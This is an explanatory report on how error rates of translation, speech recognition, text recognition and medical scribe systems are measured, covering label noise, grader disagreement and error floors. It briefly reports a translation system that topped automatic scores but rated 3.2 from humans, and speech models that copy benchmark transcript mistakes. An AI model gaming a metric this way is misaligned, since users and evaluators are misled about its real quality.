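When judging accuracy, even professionals had no significant preference for the human version if they saw one sentence at a time, but they significantly preferred it when they saw the whole document. A system that translates each sentence separately can use two different names for the same organisation, or the wrong pronoun for someone introduced earlier, and readers can't detect these errors from a single sentence. When judging fluency, the professionals preferred the human version with or without the rest of the document.

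*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that about half of the "Chinese" source sentences came from English articles that translators had put into Chinese for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so translating it back is easier. Human translations were rated higher than machine translations on the sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human and machine translations apart. The paper also found serious flaws in some of the human translations, so the standard that Microsoft's system had matched was not especially high.

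The dispute was about how to test the software. Microsoft's translations were the same throughout, and whether they matched human translators' work depended on who judged them, how much text the judges saw and where the sentences came from.

### What the WMT contests found in 2025

WMT has since acted on most of these criticisms. For the 2025 contest, the organisers used only texts originally written in the source language and gave the systems whole documents (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For most language pairs, graders marked each error as minor or major, then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Each language pair had different graders, so scores in this table are comparable only within a row.

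| Translation | Best system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
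| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or joint first among the machines in 14 of 16 language pairs, and it matched or beat the human translation in ten of those. The human translation was in the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that included one. This is a much stronger result than Microsoft's in 2018, because the graders saw whole documents and the source texts were not themselves translations.

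The criticism about raters still applies. Professional translators or linguists graded six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation reached the top group in five of them. Paid crowd workers or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students graded the other nine, and the human translation reached the top group in only one. The languages also differ, so this doesn't prove that experts would have reversed the other results, but it is what one would expect from Toral and colleagues' findings.

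A system can match the human translation and still make errors. The organisers note that professionals made the human translations without the extra checking that a sworn or published translation gets. In an additional analysis of 40 documents in Serbian, a researcher with translation experience marked every error. Errors covered 5.8% of the words in Gemini's translations, 7.8% in the human ones and 8.3% in those by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

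That analysis did not separate major errors from minor ones. The official grading did, but its published averages for each language pair include all human-graded translations, even those from weak systems. The average was 0.2 major errors per passage of roughly 100 words for English to Japanese and 1.7 for English to Icelandic. The best systems presumably made fewer.

For most passages, at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, but the best single system often scored below 90. If those scores are accurate, a better system could avoid many of the remaining errors. But when graders are inconsistent, the highest of nearly 20 scores will overstate the quality of the translation.

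### Languages with little training data

Icelandic and Estonian have far fewer speakers than Japanese or Russian, and far less text for training. In both, the best system scored below 80, clearly lower than the human translation. In Icelandic, the best system scored 77.6 and the next 68.3, so a user who picks the second-best system loses more quality than in most of the larger languages.

Systems can score well even on languages with little data. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, had one of the highest scores, though WMT counts it among the two languages with the least data in the contest. Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, had the lowest, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the graders hardly agreed with each other, so we can't tell from these scores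 how far the machines are behind a competent translator.

Many systems failed at translating into Egyptian Arabic because they wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, the formal variety used in news and official documents. One of them, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first in automatic scoring but got 3.2 out of 100 from human graders. Its developers had used similar scoring software in training. Automatic scores can therefore rise substantially without the translations getting any better for readers.

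### Why WMT scores don't form a series

The organisers made the 2025 test harder. They used a program to predict which news, speech and social media texts would be difficult, and kept those. They then had people grade only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. A fall in scores from one year to the next could therefore come entirely from the harder texts.

Comparing machines with people on the same texts avoids part of this problem, since harder texts are harder for both. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation was in the top group in seven of 11 language pairs in 2024. Machine translation from English to Spanish was already close to flawless. A year later, the human translation was in the top group in six of 15 pairs, which suggests that machines gained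 on people, but the language pairs were not the same.

The method changed again in 2026. Instead of scoring each translation separately, WMT planned to use contrastive evaluation, in which graders compare translations with each other, and to have people grade nearly all the systems. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a findings paper on the new method. Such comparisons are good for ranking systems, but they don't produce scores that can be compared with those from 2025.

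### Harmful errors in medical translation

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) directly measured how often a translation could hurt someone, which none of these scores does. The study ran 100 sets of instructions that doctors had written for patients going home, 647 sentences in all, through Google Translate. It translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors that could cause clinically significant harm appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. One Chinese translation changed a warning to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, into one to stop taking soybean.

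Each set of instructions has six or seven sentences. If errors were independent, about 12% of patients given Spanish translations and about 42% of those given Chinese translations would get at least one potentially harmful sentence. Both shares would be lower if errors clustered in some sets of instructions.

These results are old. Current language models would very likely do better on the same sentences, but it is unclear how much better, because serious errors can persist when general quality is high, as O'Kane and colleagues found for dictation.

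### Which error rates fell

The table sorts the results for dictation, text recognition and translation by whether they show a trend.

| System | Fell | Stayed level | Cannot be compared over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical dictation and scribes | Word errors in simulated consultations, although the tests differed | No series on a fixed test | Errors in dictated notes in 2003 and 2016; serious errors in 2016 and 2026 |
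| Text recognition | Character errors in IAM handwriting; shortfall of successive PaddleOCR-VL versions on OmniDocBench 1.6 | DeepSeek-OCR and its successor on Real5-OmniDocBench | Scores on different versions of OmniDocBench; old newspapers and old books |
| Machine translation | Probably the lead of human translators over the best system, in well-resourced languages | No series on a fixed test | WMT scores from year to year; harmful errors in medical text |

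## Mistakes in reference answers and differences between graders

A scoring program counts an error whenever an output differs from its reference answer, even if the reference answer is the one that's wrong. This hardly mattered when speech recognition systems got a fifth of words wrong. The best systems now get a few words in a hundred wrong, and some reference answers contain at least as many mistakes as the outputs.

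### How label noise hides progress

Consider a test with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a patient mentioned an allergy. The system is wrong on a share e of the questions and the reference answer is wrong on a share h. If their mistakes are independent, there are two ways for them to differ. The system can be wrong where the reference answer is right, which happens on a share e(1 − h) of questions, or right where the reference answer is wrong, which happens on a share h(1 − e). When both are wrong they agree, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and the evaluator marks the output as correct. So

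measured error = e(1 − h) + h(1 − e) = e + h − 2eh

The table shows what happens when 2% of the reference answers are wrong and the system's true error rate keeps halving.

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Relative fall in the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.84% | – |
| 2% | 3.92% | 33% |
| 1% | 2.96% | 24% |
| 0.5% | 2.48% | 16% |
| 0.25% | 2.24% | 10% |

The measured error rate levels off at 2%, so a learning curve fitted to the middle column would have a floor there, even though the system is still improving as fast as ever.

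With 2% label noise, the fall from 1% to 0.5% shows up as 0.48 percentage points instead of 0.5, but it is harder to tell from chance. Suppose an evaluator runs one test of 10,000 questions before an update and another after it. With perfect reference answers, the measured fall would be about four times the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation, but with 2% label noise it would be only about twice as large.

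An evaluator who knows h can calculate the true error rate as e = (measured error − h) / (1 − 2h), but few evaluators know h accurately. If the measured rate is 2.96% and h could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%.

A transcribed word can be wrong in many ways, so two independent mistakes rarely match, and the last term shrinks from 2eh to about eh. At these rates the change is negligible (2.98% instead of 2.96%). The assumption of independence matters more. If the software and the transcriber both get the same mumbled word wrong, the program counts one error instead of two, or none if they write the same wrong word.

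### Human error rates on Switchboard

Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss topics such as sports and politics, is the best-known benchmark whose reference answers limit how low measured error rates can go. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that a good system got 43% of words wrong in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004, and that IBM's latest system got 8.0% wrong. The test recordings changed over the years, but the later results in the next table all come from the same 40 speakers and roughly 21,000 words.

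| Date | Error rate of the system | Error rate of human transcribers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8.0% | about 4% (older estimate) |
| 2016 | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| March 2017 | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| August 2017 | 5.1% | no new measurement |
| 2021 | 4.3% | no new measurement |

Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced the older 4% estimate of human error to a "personal communication" with no further data.

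The 5.9% error rate for professional transcribers comes from Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Microsoft sent the test recordings through its usual transcription service, where one person typed and a second corrected. Nobody told the transcribers that this was an experiment, and they heard the same short clips as the software, without the rest of the conversation. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8%, and the company announced that the system had matched professional transcribers.

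IBM's researchers thought 5.9% was too high for the human error rate and measured it themselves. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) used three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts and had a fourth person check their work. After the check, their error rates were 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2%. IBM took the lowest as the human rate, so its own system, at 5.5%, had not reached parity. Five months later, in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported 5.1% for Microsoft's system, and the company announced a new milestone.

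The gap between the two human measurements was much larger on CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers got 11.3% of words wrong and IBM's best transcriber 6.8%. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did better because they could listen to whole conversations. Stolcke and Droppo also point out that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would do better still, so the human error rate depends on how much effort goes into the transcription. A year later, the dispute over human parity in translation was also about how the experimenters had set up the human side of the comparison.

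All these human rates come from comparing one person's transcript with another's. The Linguistic Data Consortium, whose conventions the reference transcripts follow, had found that on similar calls very careful transcribers differed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Many of the differences are trivial. Stolcke and Droppo list the most common ones, such as "was" for "is" and "in" for "and". Microsoft's system lost five points for writing "jeeze" instead of "jeez", and the human transcribers lost seven for spelling the name Bentsy as "Bensi".

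If two careful transcribers differ on about 4.3% of words and are equally often at fault, each is wrong on slightly more than 2%. Reference transcripts of that quality would add about two percentage points to any system's measured error rate. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports the best published system, with a measured error rate of 4.3%, and describes that rate as practically the limit of the benchmark. The rough prediction is that the system's true error rate was a little over 2%.

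In 2022 researchers corrected the Switchboard reference transcripts and departed from the official scoring rules, and the record error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. Some commercial systems that had looked worse than people scored below 5%. The drop matches the prediction partly by luck, because the disagreement figures come from other calls and the researchers changed the references and the scoring together. Label noise alone may therefore explain less than two points, but nearly half of the errors in the record result depended on how the benchmark was built and scored.

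Faulty references exaggerated the slowdown on Switchboard but didn't cause it. From 2017 to 2021 the record error rate fell from 5.1% to 4.3%, a relative fall of 16% in four years. Subtracting the same two percentage points from both figures makes the fall 3.1% to 2.3%, or 26%. That is still much slower than between 2015 and 2017, when the same adjustment gives a fall of almost half in two years.

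The human error rate was not a lower limit for machines either. In 2017 Saon and colleagues called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream". In 2021 Tüske and colleagues' system reached an error rate of 6.8% on CallHome, the same as IBM's best human transcriber.

### More than one correct transcript

A recording often has several correct transcripts, so correcting a reference transcript can mean choosing between them. In 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI systems, corrected two of the speech test sets it uses but dropped a third because fixing it would have required too many judgement calls.

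Human transcripts of Hindi speech can differ substantially. For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,050 short recordings of people across India describing pictures. Three transcribers from the speaker's own district independently transcribed each recording, and supervisors checked their work. Each pair of transcript sets still differed on 10.4% to 13.3% of words. After the team removed differences in punctuation and markup, three quarters of the recordings still had three different transcripts. Hindi speakers mix in English words, and many words have more than one accepted spelling.

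The team then tested ten speech recognition systems, giving credit for a word if it matched any of the available transcripts. The average error rate was 24.8% with one transcript as the reference, 19.7% with two, and 17.8% with three. More than a quarter of the errors counted against a single transcript were therefore words that another competent transcriber had also written. This scoring could be too generous, since it lets a system match one transcriber on one word and another on the next, but annotators who listened to 242 recordings found that the combined reference was a correct transcript in 241.

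The ten systems ranked in the same order however many transcripts Pulikodan and colleagues scored them against. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an error rate of 12.3% against three human transcripts. A human transcript scored against the other two had an error rate of 6.6%, even though it had fewer chances to match. So variation between transcribers raised all the error rates, but the systems also made many mistakes of their own.

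Clear speech in a language with more settled spelling has less of this variation, but its error rates are also lower. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) estimates that 1% to 2% of words in clear speech have more than one acceptable written form. If a system has a measured error rate of 3% and 1.5 percentage points come from acceptable variants of such words, half of its measured errors are spurious.

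The choice of reference transcript can also change which speech recognition system ranks first. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) scored 11 systems on recordings of people who stutter, once against the words the speaker intended and once against every sound and repetition, and the ranking changed substantially. Some systems tended to tidy up speech, which suits a doctor dictating a letter, while others tended to transcribe it literally, which suits a therapist assessing a stutter. Both sets of transcripts are valid, so better proofreading would not settle which system has the lower error rate.

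### Models that reproduce mistakes in the reference

In the cases discussed so far, label noise makes systems look worse than they are. It can also make them look better than they are, if they learn the habits of the people who wrote the reference answers.

Sedukhin and Kostin observed this when they trained two versions of OpenAI's Whisper further on Russian voice messages, saving copies during training. They also retranscribed 500 test recordings from the same collection, listing every acceptable variant. The medium-sized model's error rate fell by about three percentage points when measured against the original transcripts, but did not fall when measured against the new ones. The model had learned the collection's spelling conventions, including its spelling of a common swear word, but had not become better at recognising speech.

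VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament, has mistakes in its reference transcripts. One has "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries", and many leave out the "thank you" before "Mr President". Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports that the average system's error rate fell by 3.5 percentage points after the firm corrected part of the test set by hand. On a corrected set of company earnings calls, the average fell by 5.6 points. The lowest error rates are now 1.7% on the corrected VoxPopuli and 4.1% on the corrected earnings calls. On VoxPopuli, the average drop was about twice the best system's remaining error rate.

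The error rate of one system, Google's Chirp 2, rose by 1.4 points on the corrected VoxPopuli transcripts, which is what would happen if its output had matched mistakes in the original transcripts.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether speech models reproduce mistakes in reference transcripts. The team, at the voice AI company Hume AI, ran four speech models on the recordings and flagged the places where all four contradicted the reference transcript in the same way. These made up about 3% of the words. Human annotators had independently marked 93% of the flagged places as mistakes, so the method is reasonably accurate. The team then checked how often each of 11 openly available models made the same mistake as the reference.

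The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes in the reference transcripts. Every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Transcribing the audio accurately would not lead a model to leave out an audible "thank you", and it would not explain why models with lower error rates do so more often.

The models could still recognise the words, since many of them made far fewer of these mistakes when a generic synthetic voice read the same text. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a parliamentary clip almost stopped the copying in five models, while adding eight seconds from another VoxPopuli clip made no difference. The models seem to recognise the sound of the benchmark and switch to its conventions. Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the models learned to do this. Some of the test speakers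 also appear in the training data, but the models copied mistakes just as often for speakers who don't.

The size of the effect follows from the share of mistakes that a model copies. Call this share c. The model still loses points on the mistakes it doesn't copy, so

measured error ≥ h(1 − c)

With h at 3%, a model that copies none of the reference mistakes cannot score below 3%, however accurately it transcribes. To score 2%, a model would have to copy at least a third of them. No model in the study was near that point, and copying 30% of the mistakes lowers a score by only about 0.9 points, which is too little to make a poor model look good. But the six best models are within 0.4 points of each other, so their order may depend on copying as much as on accuracy.

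Mistakes in a test set's reference answers can keep the measured error rate from falling even as systems improve. Once developers have trained or selected models on similar data for long enough, the measured rate can start to fall again without any improvement for users.

### Graders that make their own mistakes

The grader is increasingly another AI system, and its mistakes may be correlated with those of the system it grades.

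Developers usually test text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud, by having a speech recogniser transcribe the audio and counting the wrong words. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) gave the same recogniser recordings of people reading the sentences used to test the systems. It missed 1.5% of common words and 33% of very rare ones. The team then used two other recognisers to check its results for two text-to-speech systems. On very rare words that at least one recogniser recognised in the human recording, the apparent error rate fell from 10–13% to 3–5%.

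Dropping the words that the grader transcribes wrongly even when a person reads them aloud would remove many of the real errors. On those words, the other recognisers found text-to-speech errors in 4% to 6% of cases, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% elsewhere. Nobody listened to the disputed words, so even the lower figures are uncertain, and Borodin and colleagues think about half of the remaining errors may be spelling variants.

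### How a reviewer's instructions change the error rate

Notes from ambient scribes are harder to grade than transcripts because someone must decide which omissions and rewordings matter. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that decision affects the result.

They put 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were British general practice recordings with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were simulated American appointments, and the team wrote the other 40. A language model searched each note twelve times, mostly for one kind of mistake at a time, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then read the full transcript and note for each of these candidates, with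 instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model decided when the two disagreed.

The panel upheld 618 candidate errors, many of them duplicates, and the team estimates that these represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. One note recorded a patient's inaudible name as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Another halved a dose of paracetamol, and a third recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible.

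The team then had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same and changing only the instruction. Instead of rejecting whatever it could, the model now had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
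|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards candidates | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the number of upheld errors from 121 to 1,023. The model still upheld every candidate it had upheld under the strict instruction, so the two standards differ in their threshold rather than in which notes they rank as worst. Replacing one strict reviewer with another model doubled the share of notes judged faulty, while adding a second model and a tie-breaker to Claude hardly changed it.

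Fox and colleagues rightly treat neither end of the range as the true error rate. A hospital that wants to know how often a note could harm someone needs a standard close to the strict one, while a doctor who has to correct every note before signing it will be more interested in the other. Problems arise when an error rate is published without the standard used to count the errors.

The standard also affects which kinds of error seem common. The strict panel upheld 32% of candidates that involved a wrong dose or measurement, which a reviewer can check against the transcript. It upheld only 6% of candidate omissions, which require a judgement about what belongs in a note. Omissions therefore made up 23% of its verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier studies with human reviewers. But the share of notes with an omission was 15%, close to the 18% in an earlier study that counted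 the same way, so the smaller share of errors does not necessarily mean that scribes had become much better at including everything.

The grading standard even changed how the products compared. Under the strict standard, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the other standard, the ratio was only 1.2, and the two worse scribes swapped ranks.

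The study has several weaknesses as an estimate of how often scribes fail. The consultations were not routine care, and the error rate depends heavily on which consultations were chosen. Verified errors appeared in 43% of notes from the British recordings but only 17% of notes from the consultations that the team wrote. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have supplied missing names and dates. Without the invented identities and dates, the overall rate falls to 24.8%. The rate may also be too low, because the panel reviewed only possible errors that the initial search had found. The panel ran only once. The study also had no notes written by doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show whether scribes make more mistakes than doctors do.

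Fox and the other authors work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that evaluation matters. They have published their prompts and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts, so others can check many of the judgements.

### Errors that clinicians confirm

One objection is that measurement problems cannot explain an error that a clinician independently confirms. For example, calling a patient Gemzar, the name of a chemotherapy drug, is a mistake under any reasonable standard.

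The clinical checks in Fox's study were small. Fox, the lead author and a physician, judged a random sample of 21 verified errors without knowing which items the panel had upheld, and agreed with 20. A clinician with no other role in the study judged 12 more and agreed with all of them. For a sample of 12, the 95% confidence interval for agreement extends down to 76%. Even if only 76% of the verified errors are real and, pessimistically, every faulty note has only one, about 24% of notes would still contain a real error, so sampling uncertainty alone can't explain away the problem.

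A more serious concern is that the clinicians may have agreed too readily. The samples also included 13 candidate errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the two clinicians judged all 13 to be real. Together they dismissed one of 46 items. Either the strict panel rejects many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept a problem once somebody has pointed it out. The study can't establish which explanation is correct.

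Other work cited by Fox and colleagues suggests that both may be true. When ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate study by a scribe vendor, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Clinicians seem to find few errors when they search for them themselves, but to accept nearly all of the suspected errors on a list they are shown. Their confirmation is good evidence about a wrong drug or an invented examination, which anyone can check against the recording, but much weaker evidence about an overall error rate.

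The objection is still right that real errors remain. Correcting the references left an error rate of 2.3% on Switchboard and 1.7% on VoxPopuli, and allowing three transcripts left 12.3% on the Hindi recordings. Graders also tend to disagree about small things, as the annotators of the dictated notes from 2016 did, while the errors most likely to hurt a patient are often the easiest to verify.

But confirming that errors exist in one year doesn't show whether there were more or fewer the year before, so it can't establish a plateau. A hospital that replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 5 as its strict reviewer could see the share of notes judged faulty fall from 55% to 28%, even if its scribe stayed the same. If it adopted a more demanding standard while the scribe improved, it could just as easily see no change.

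To measure a trend, an evaluator has to apply one standard to old and new outputs. Fox and colleagues published their prompts, so others can test next year's scribes the same way if the reviewing models are still available. But a later team with a better grader could not score this year's notes, because Fox's team withheld them over restrictions in the vendors' terms of service.

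## Missing information in the input and errors in the training data

Correct reference answers and consistent graders would remove only some of the errors that evaluators count. A system can also be wrong because its input lacks the information needed to determine the answer, or because it learned the wrong answer from its training data.

### The lowest possible error rate

For a system that chooses one label for each input, the irreducible error is

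irreducible error = 1 − E[max P(y | x)]

Here x is the input, y is a possible label, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is correct given x. The best possible system always chooses the most likely label, so its chance of being right is the largest of these probabilities, max P(y | x). E is the average over all the inputs the system receives.

Suppose a cough covers the middle of a drug name, and the remaining sounds fit both hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, which relieves itching. If the doctors at a clinic mean hydralazine in 70% of such recordings, the best system writes hydralazine every time and is wrong in the other 30%, all of them for patients who should get hydroxyzine. If coughs obscure 2% of drug names in this way and the rest are clear, the irreducible error is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6% of drug names.

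The 0.6% floor applies to writing down the right drug from this recording alone. If the system can also read the patient's medication list, and the list settles four out of five unclear names, the floor falls to 0.12%. A longer recording might also help, for example by including a remark about itching. Asking the doctor could settle nearly all the remaining cases. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had no patient records, so their floor was probably higher than in a clinic that connects its scribe to its records.

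Extra information lowers the error floor only if it sometimes changes the best guess. Suppose knowing the patient's age changes the probability of hydralazine from 70% to 80% for half the patients and to 60% for the other half. Hydralazine is still the best guess for everyone, and it is still wrong 30% of the time.

Human error rates can overestimate the error floor, which cannot be calculated directly for real recordings because nobody knows P(y | x). In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe speech with background noise, and let them pause and replay it. The listeners had a word error rate of 14.4%. Seven speech recognisers had error rates between 5.0% and 41.8% on the same recordings, so the floor there is no higher than about 5%. About a third of the human errors probably had nothing to do with noise, since the listeners also got 4.9%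 of words wrong in clean recordings.

De Oliveira and colleagues also put the noisy recordings through five noise-removal programs. All five lowered the accuracy of both the listeners and the best recogniser, although they helped the weakest recogniser. A program working only from the recording can't restore information the recording lacks, but it can remove faint traces of speech that a good recogniser would have used.

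### Estimating the floor of a real dataset

For tasks with two possible labels, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the floor from disagreement between people. If 45 out of 50 people say that a blurry picture shows an animal, the estimated probability of "animal" is 90%, and the best possible answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The estimated floor is the average of this minority share over all the pictures:

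estimated floor = average of min(c, 1 − c)

where c is the share of people who chose the first label. With two labels this is the same as the general formula, because the smaller probability is one minus the larger.

The team tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The task was to separate shirts, coats and three other kinds of garment from everything else. The estimated floor on the error rate was 3.48%. An ordinary neural network got 3.85% wrong when scored against labels drawn at random from people's answers. If the estimate is right, better software could remove only about a tenth of those errors.

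On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one network's error rate was below the floor estimated by the method, which should be impossible. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had adapted to the test pictures, but its error rate was still below the floor on a fresh set. More likely, the labels used to score the network and the labels used to estimate the floor came from different tasks. The creators of CIFAR-10 had found the photographs by searching for words such as "frog", then shrunk them to 32 by 32 pixels and had people remove mistakes. For the estimate, about 50 people per picture had to name the object from the shrunken version alone, so they disagreed more. Measured against their labels, the network's error rate was at or slightly above the floor.

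The estimate therefore measures how much people disagree, which depends on their care and eyesight as well as on the picture. It can also be too low. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the estimated floor is zero when each picture has only one label, because there is no disagreement to measure.

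Ushio and colleagues correct for hesitant labellers by rescaling the shares with one trusted label per picture. This works if the labellers rank the pictures correctly from least to most likely to show an animal, but a poor rescaling method can still give the wrong floor. Suppose half the pictures show animals and all of them are clear. A method that assigns every picture a 50% chance is right on average, yet it puts the floor at 50% when the true floor is zero. Both versions also handle only two labels, so they cannot be applied directly to a transcript, where each word could be any of thousands.

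### Random and systematic mistakes in training data

Mistakes in training data can change which answer the system learns to give, but they don't change the irreducible error, because they don't change what the input contains. The next table uses the example of the two drugs again, on the assumption that the system learns to write whichever name is more common in the training transcripts of unclear recordings.

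| Mistakes in the training transcripts | Share labelled hydralazine | What the system learns to write | Error rate on unclear recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Hydralazine | 30% |
| 30% of all labels swapped, in both directions | 58% | Hydralazine | 30% |
| 30% of hydralazine labels changed to hydroxyzine | 49% | Hydroxyzine | 70% |

The third row has fewer wrong labels than the second (21% of the total against 30%), but they are all swapped in the same direction, so they reverse the answer. In general, a system still learns the best answer for each kind of input if that answer remains the most common one for that kind in the training data. A system trained on a dataset with 1% wrong labels overall can still learn the wrong name for one drug if most of the mistakes concern that drug. If there are two labels and each is swapped for the other at the same rate, the best answer remains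 the most common as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. With many labels, random mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, so the correct one can remain the most common even when most labels are wrong.

Random labeling mistakes slow learning because they narrow the gap between how often the correct label appears and how often incorrect ones do. For a clear recording with two possible labels, the gap is 40 percentage points if 30% of labels are wrong and 20 points if 40% are wrong. Detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples.

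In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, adding more and more randomly labelled examples to the correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still read more than 90% of test digits correctly. On average, the right digit had 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit had 10, so the right answer was still the most common. However, networks trained on the original labels have got as few as 0.21% of these digits wrong, and Rolnick and colleagues found that noisier data required considerably more examples. For a system with a fixed amount of data, random mistakes can therefore raise the residual error rate even though they leave the best answer unchanged.

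More data doesn't help when the mistakes are systematic. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) describes a dataset for teaching voice assistants to recognise when a caller has finished speaking. The first labels came from a rule that marked the caller as "not finished" if a pause fell inside one segment of the human transcript. When a person listened to 197 clips without seeing the labels, the rule's "not finished" labels were right only 44.4% of the time. The rule had mostly recorded where the transcriber started a new line. A larger dataset labelled by the same rule would have contained the same mistake.

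Santhoshkumar replaced the rule with an AI model that took the audio as input. Its labels matched the human listener's on 97.5% of the clips, and labelling the original set cost less than six dollars. The new labels are probably about 97% accurate, though this estimate relies on one listener. The best detector trained on them was right 86% of the time, so label mistakes no longer explain most of its errors.

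### Invented text in Whisper's transcripts

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it in April and May 2023 on 13,140 short recordings from interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. They judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful, because they contained violence, made-up facts about people or false claims of authority. When one speaker described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

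The true rate was probably higher. The team looked for passages that changed between two runs on the same recording, so it missed any invented text that Whisper repeated word for word.

Koenecke and colleagues propose two causes for the text that Whisper invents. One is its design, since Whisper predicts likely text, as a language model does, even when the audio contains little information about what was said. The other is long pauses. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia was sound without speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Some of the invented text, such as "Thank you for watching!", sounds like the end of an online video, which suggests that Whisper learned it from video subtitles.

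*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) also traces the invented text to Whisper's design. Missing information can't explain this text when nobody is speaking, because the correct transcript of a silent recording is clearly empty.

Other products showed that these errors were avoidable. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. That comparison favoured the rivals, because the team had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed. But *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 6,185 recordings, again found inventions only in Whisper's transcripts, at a rate of at least 0.9%. Those transcripts date from October 2023.

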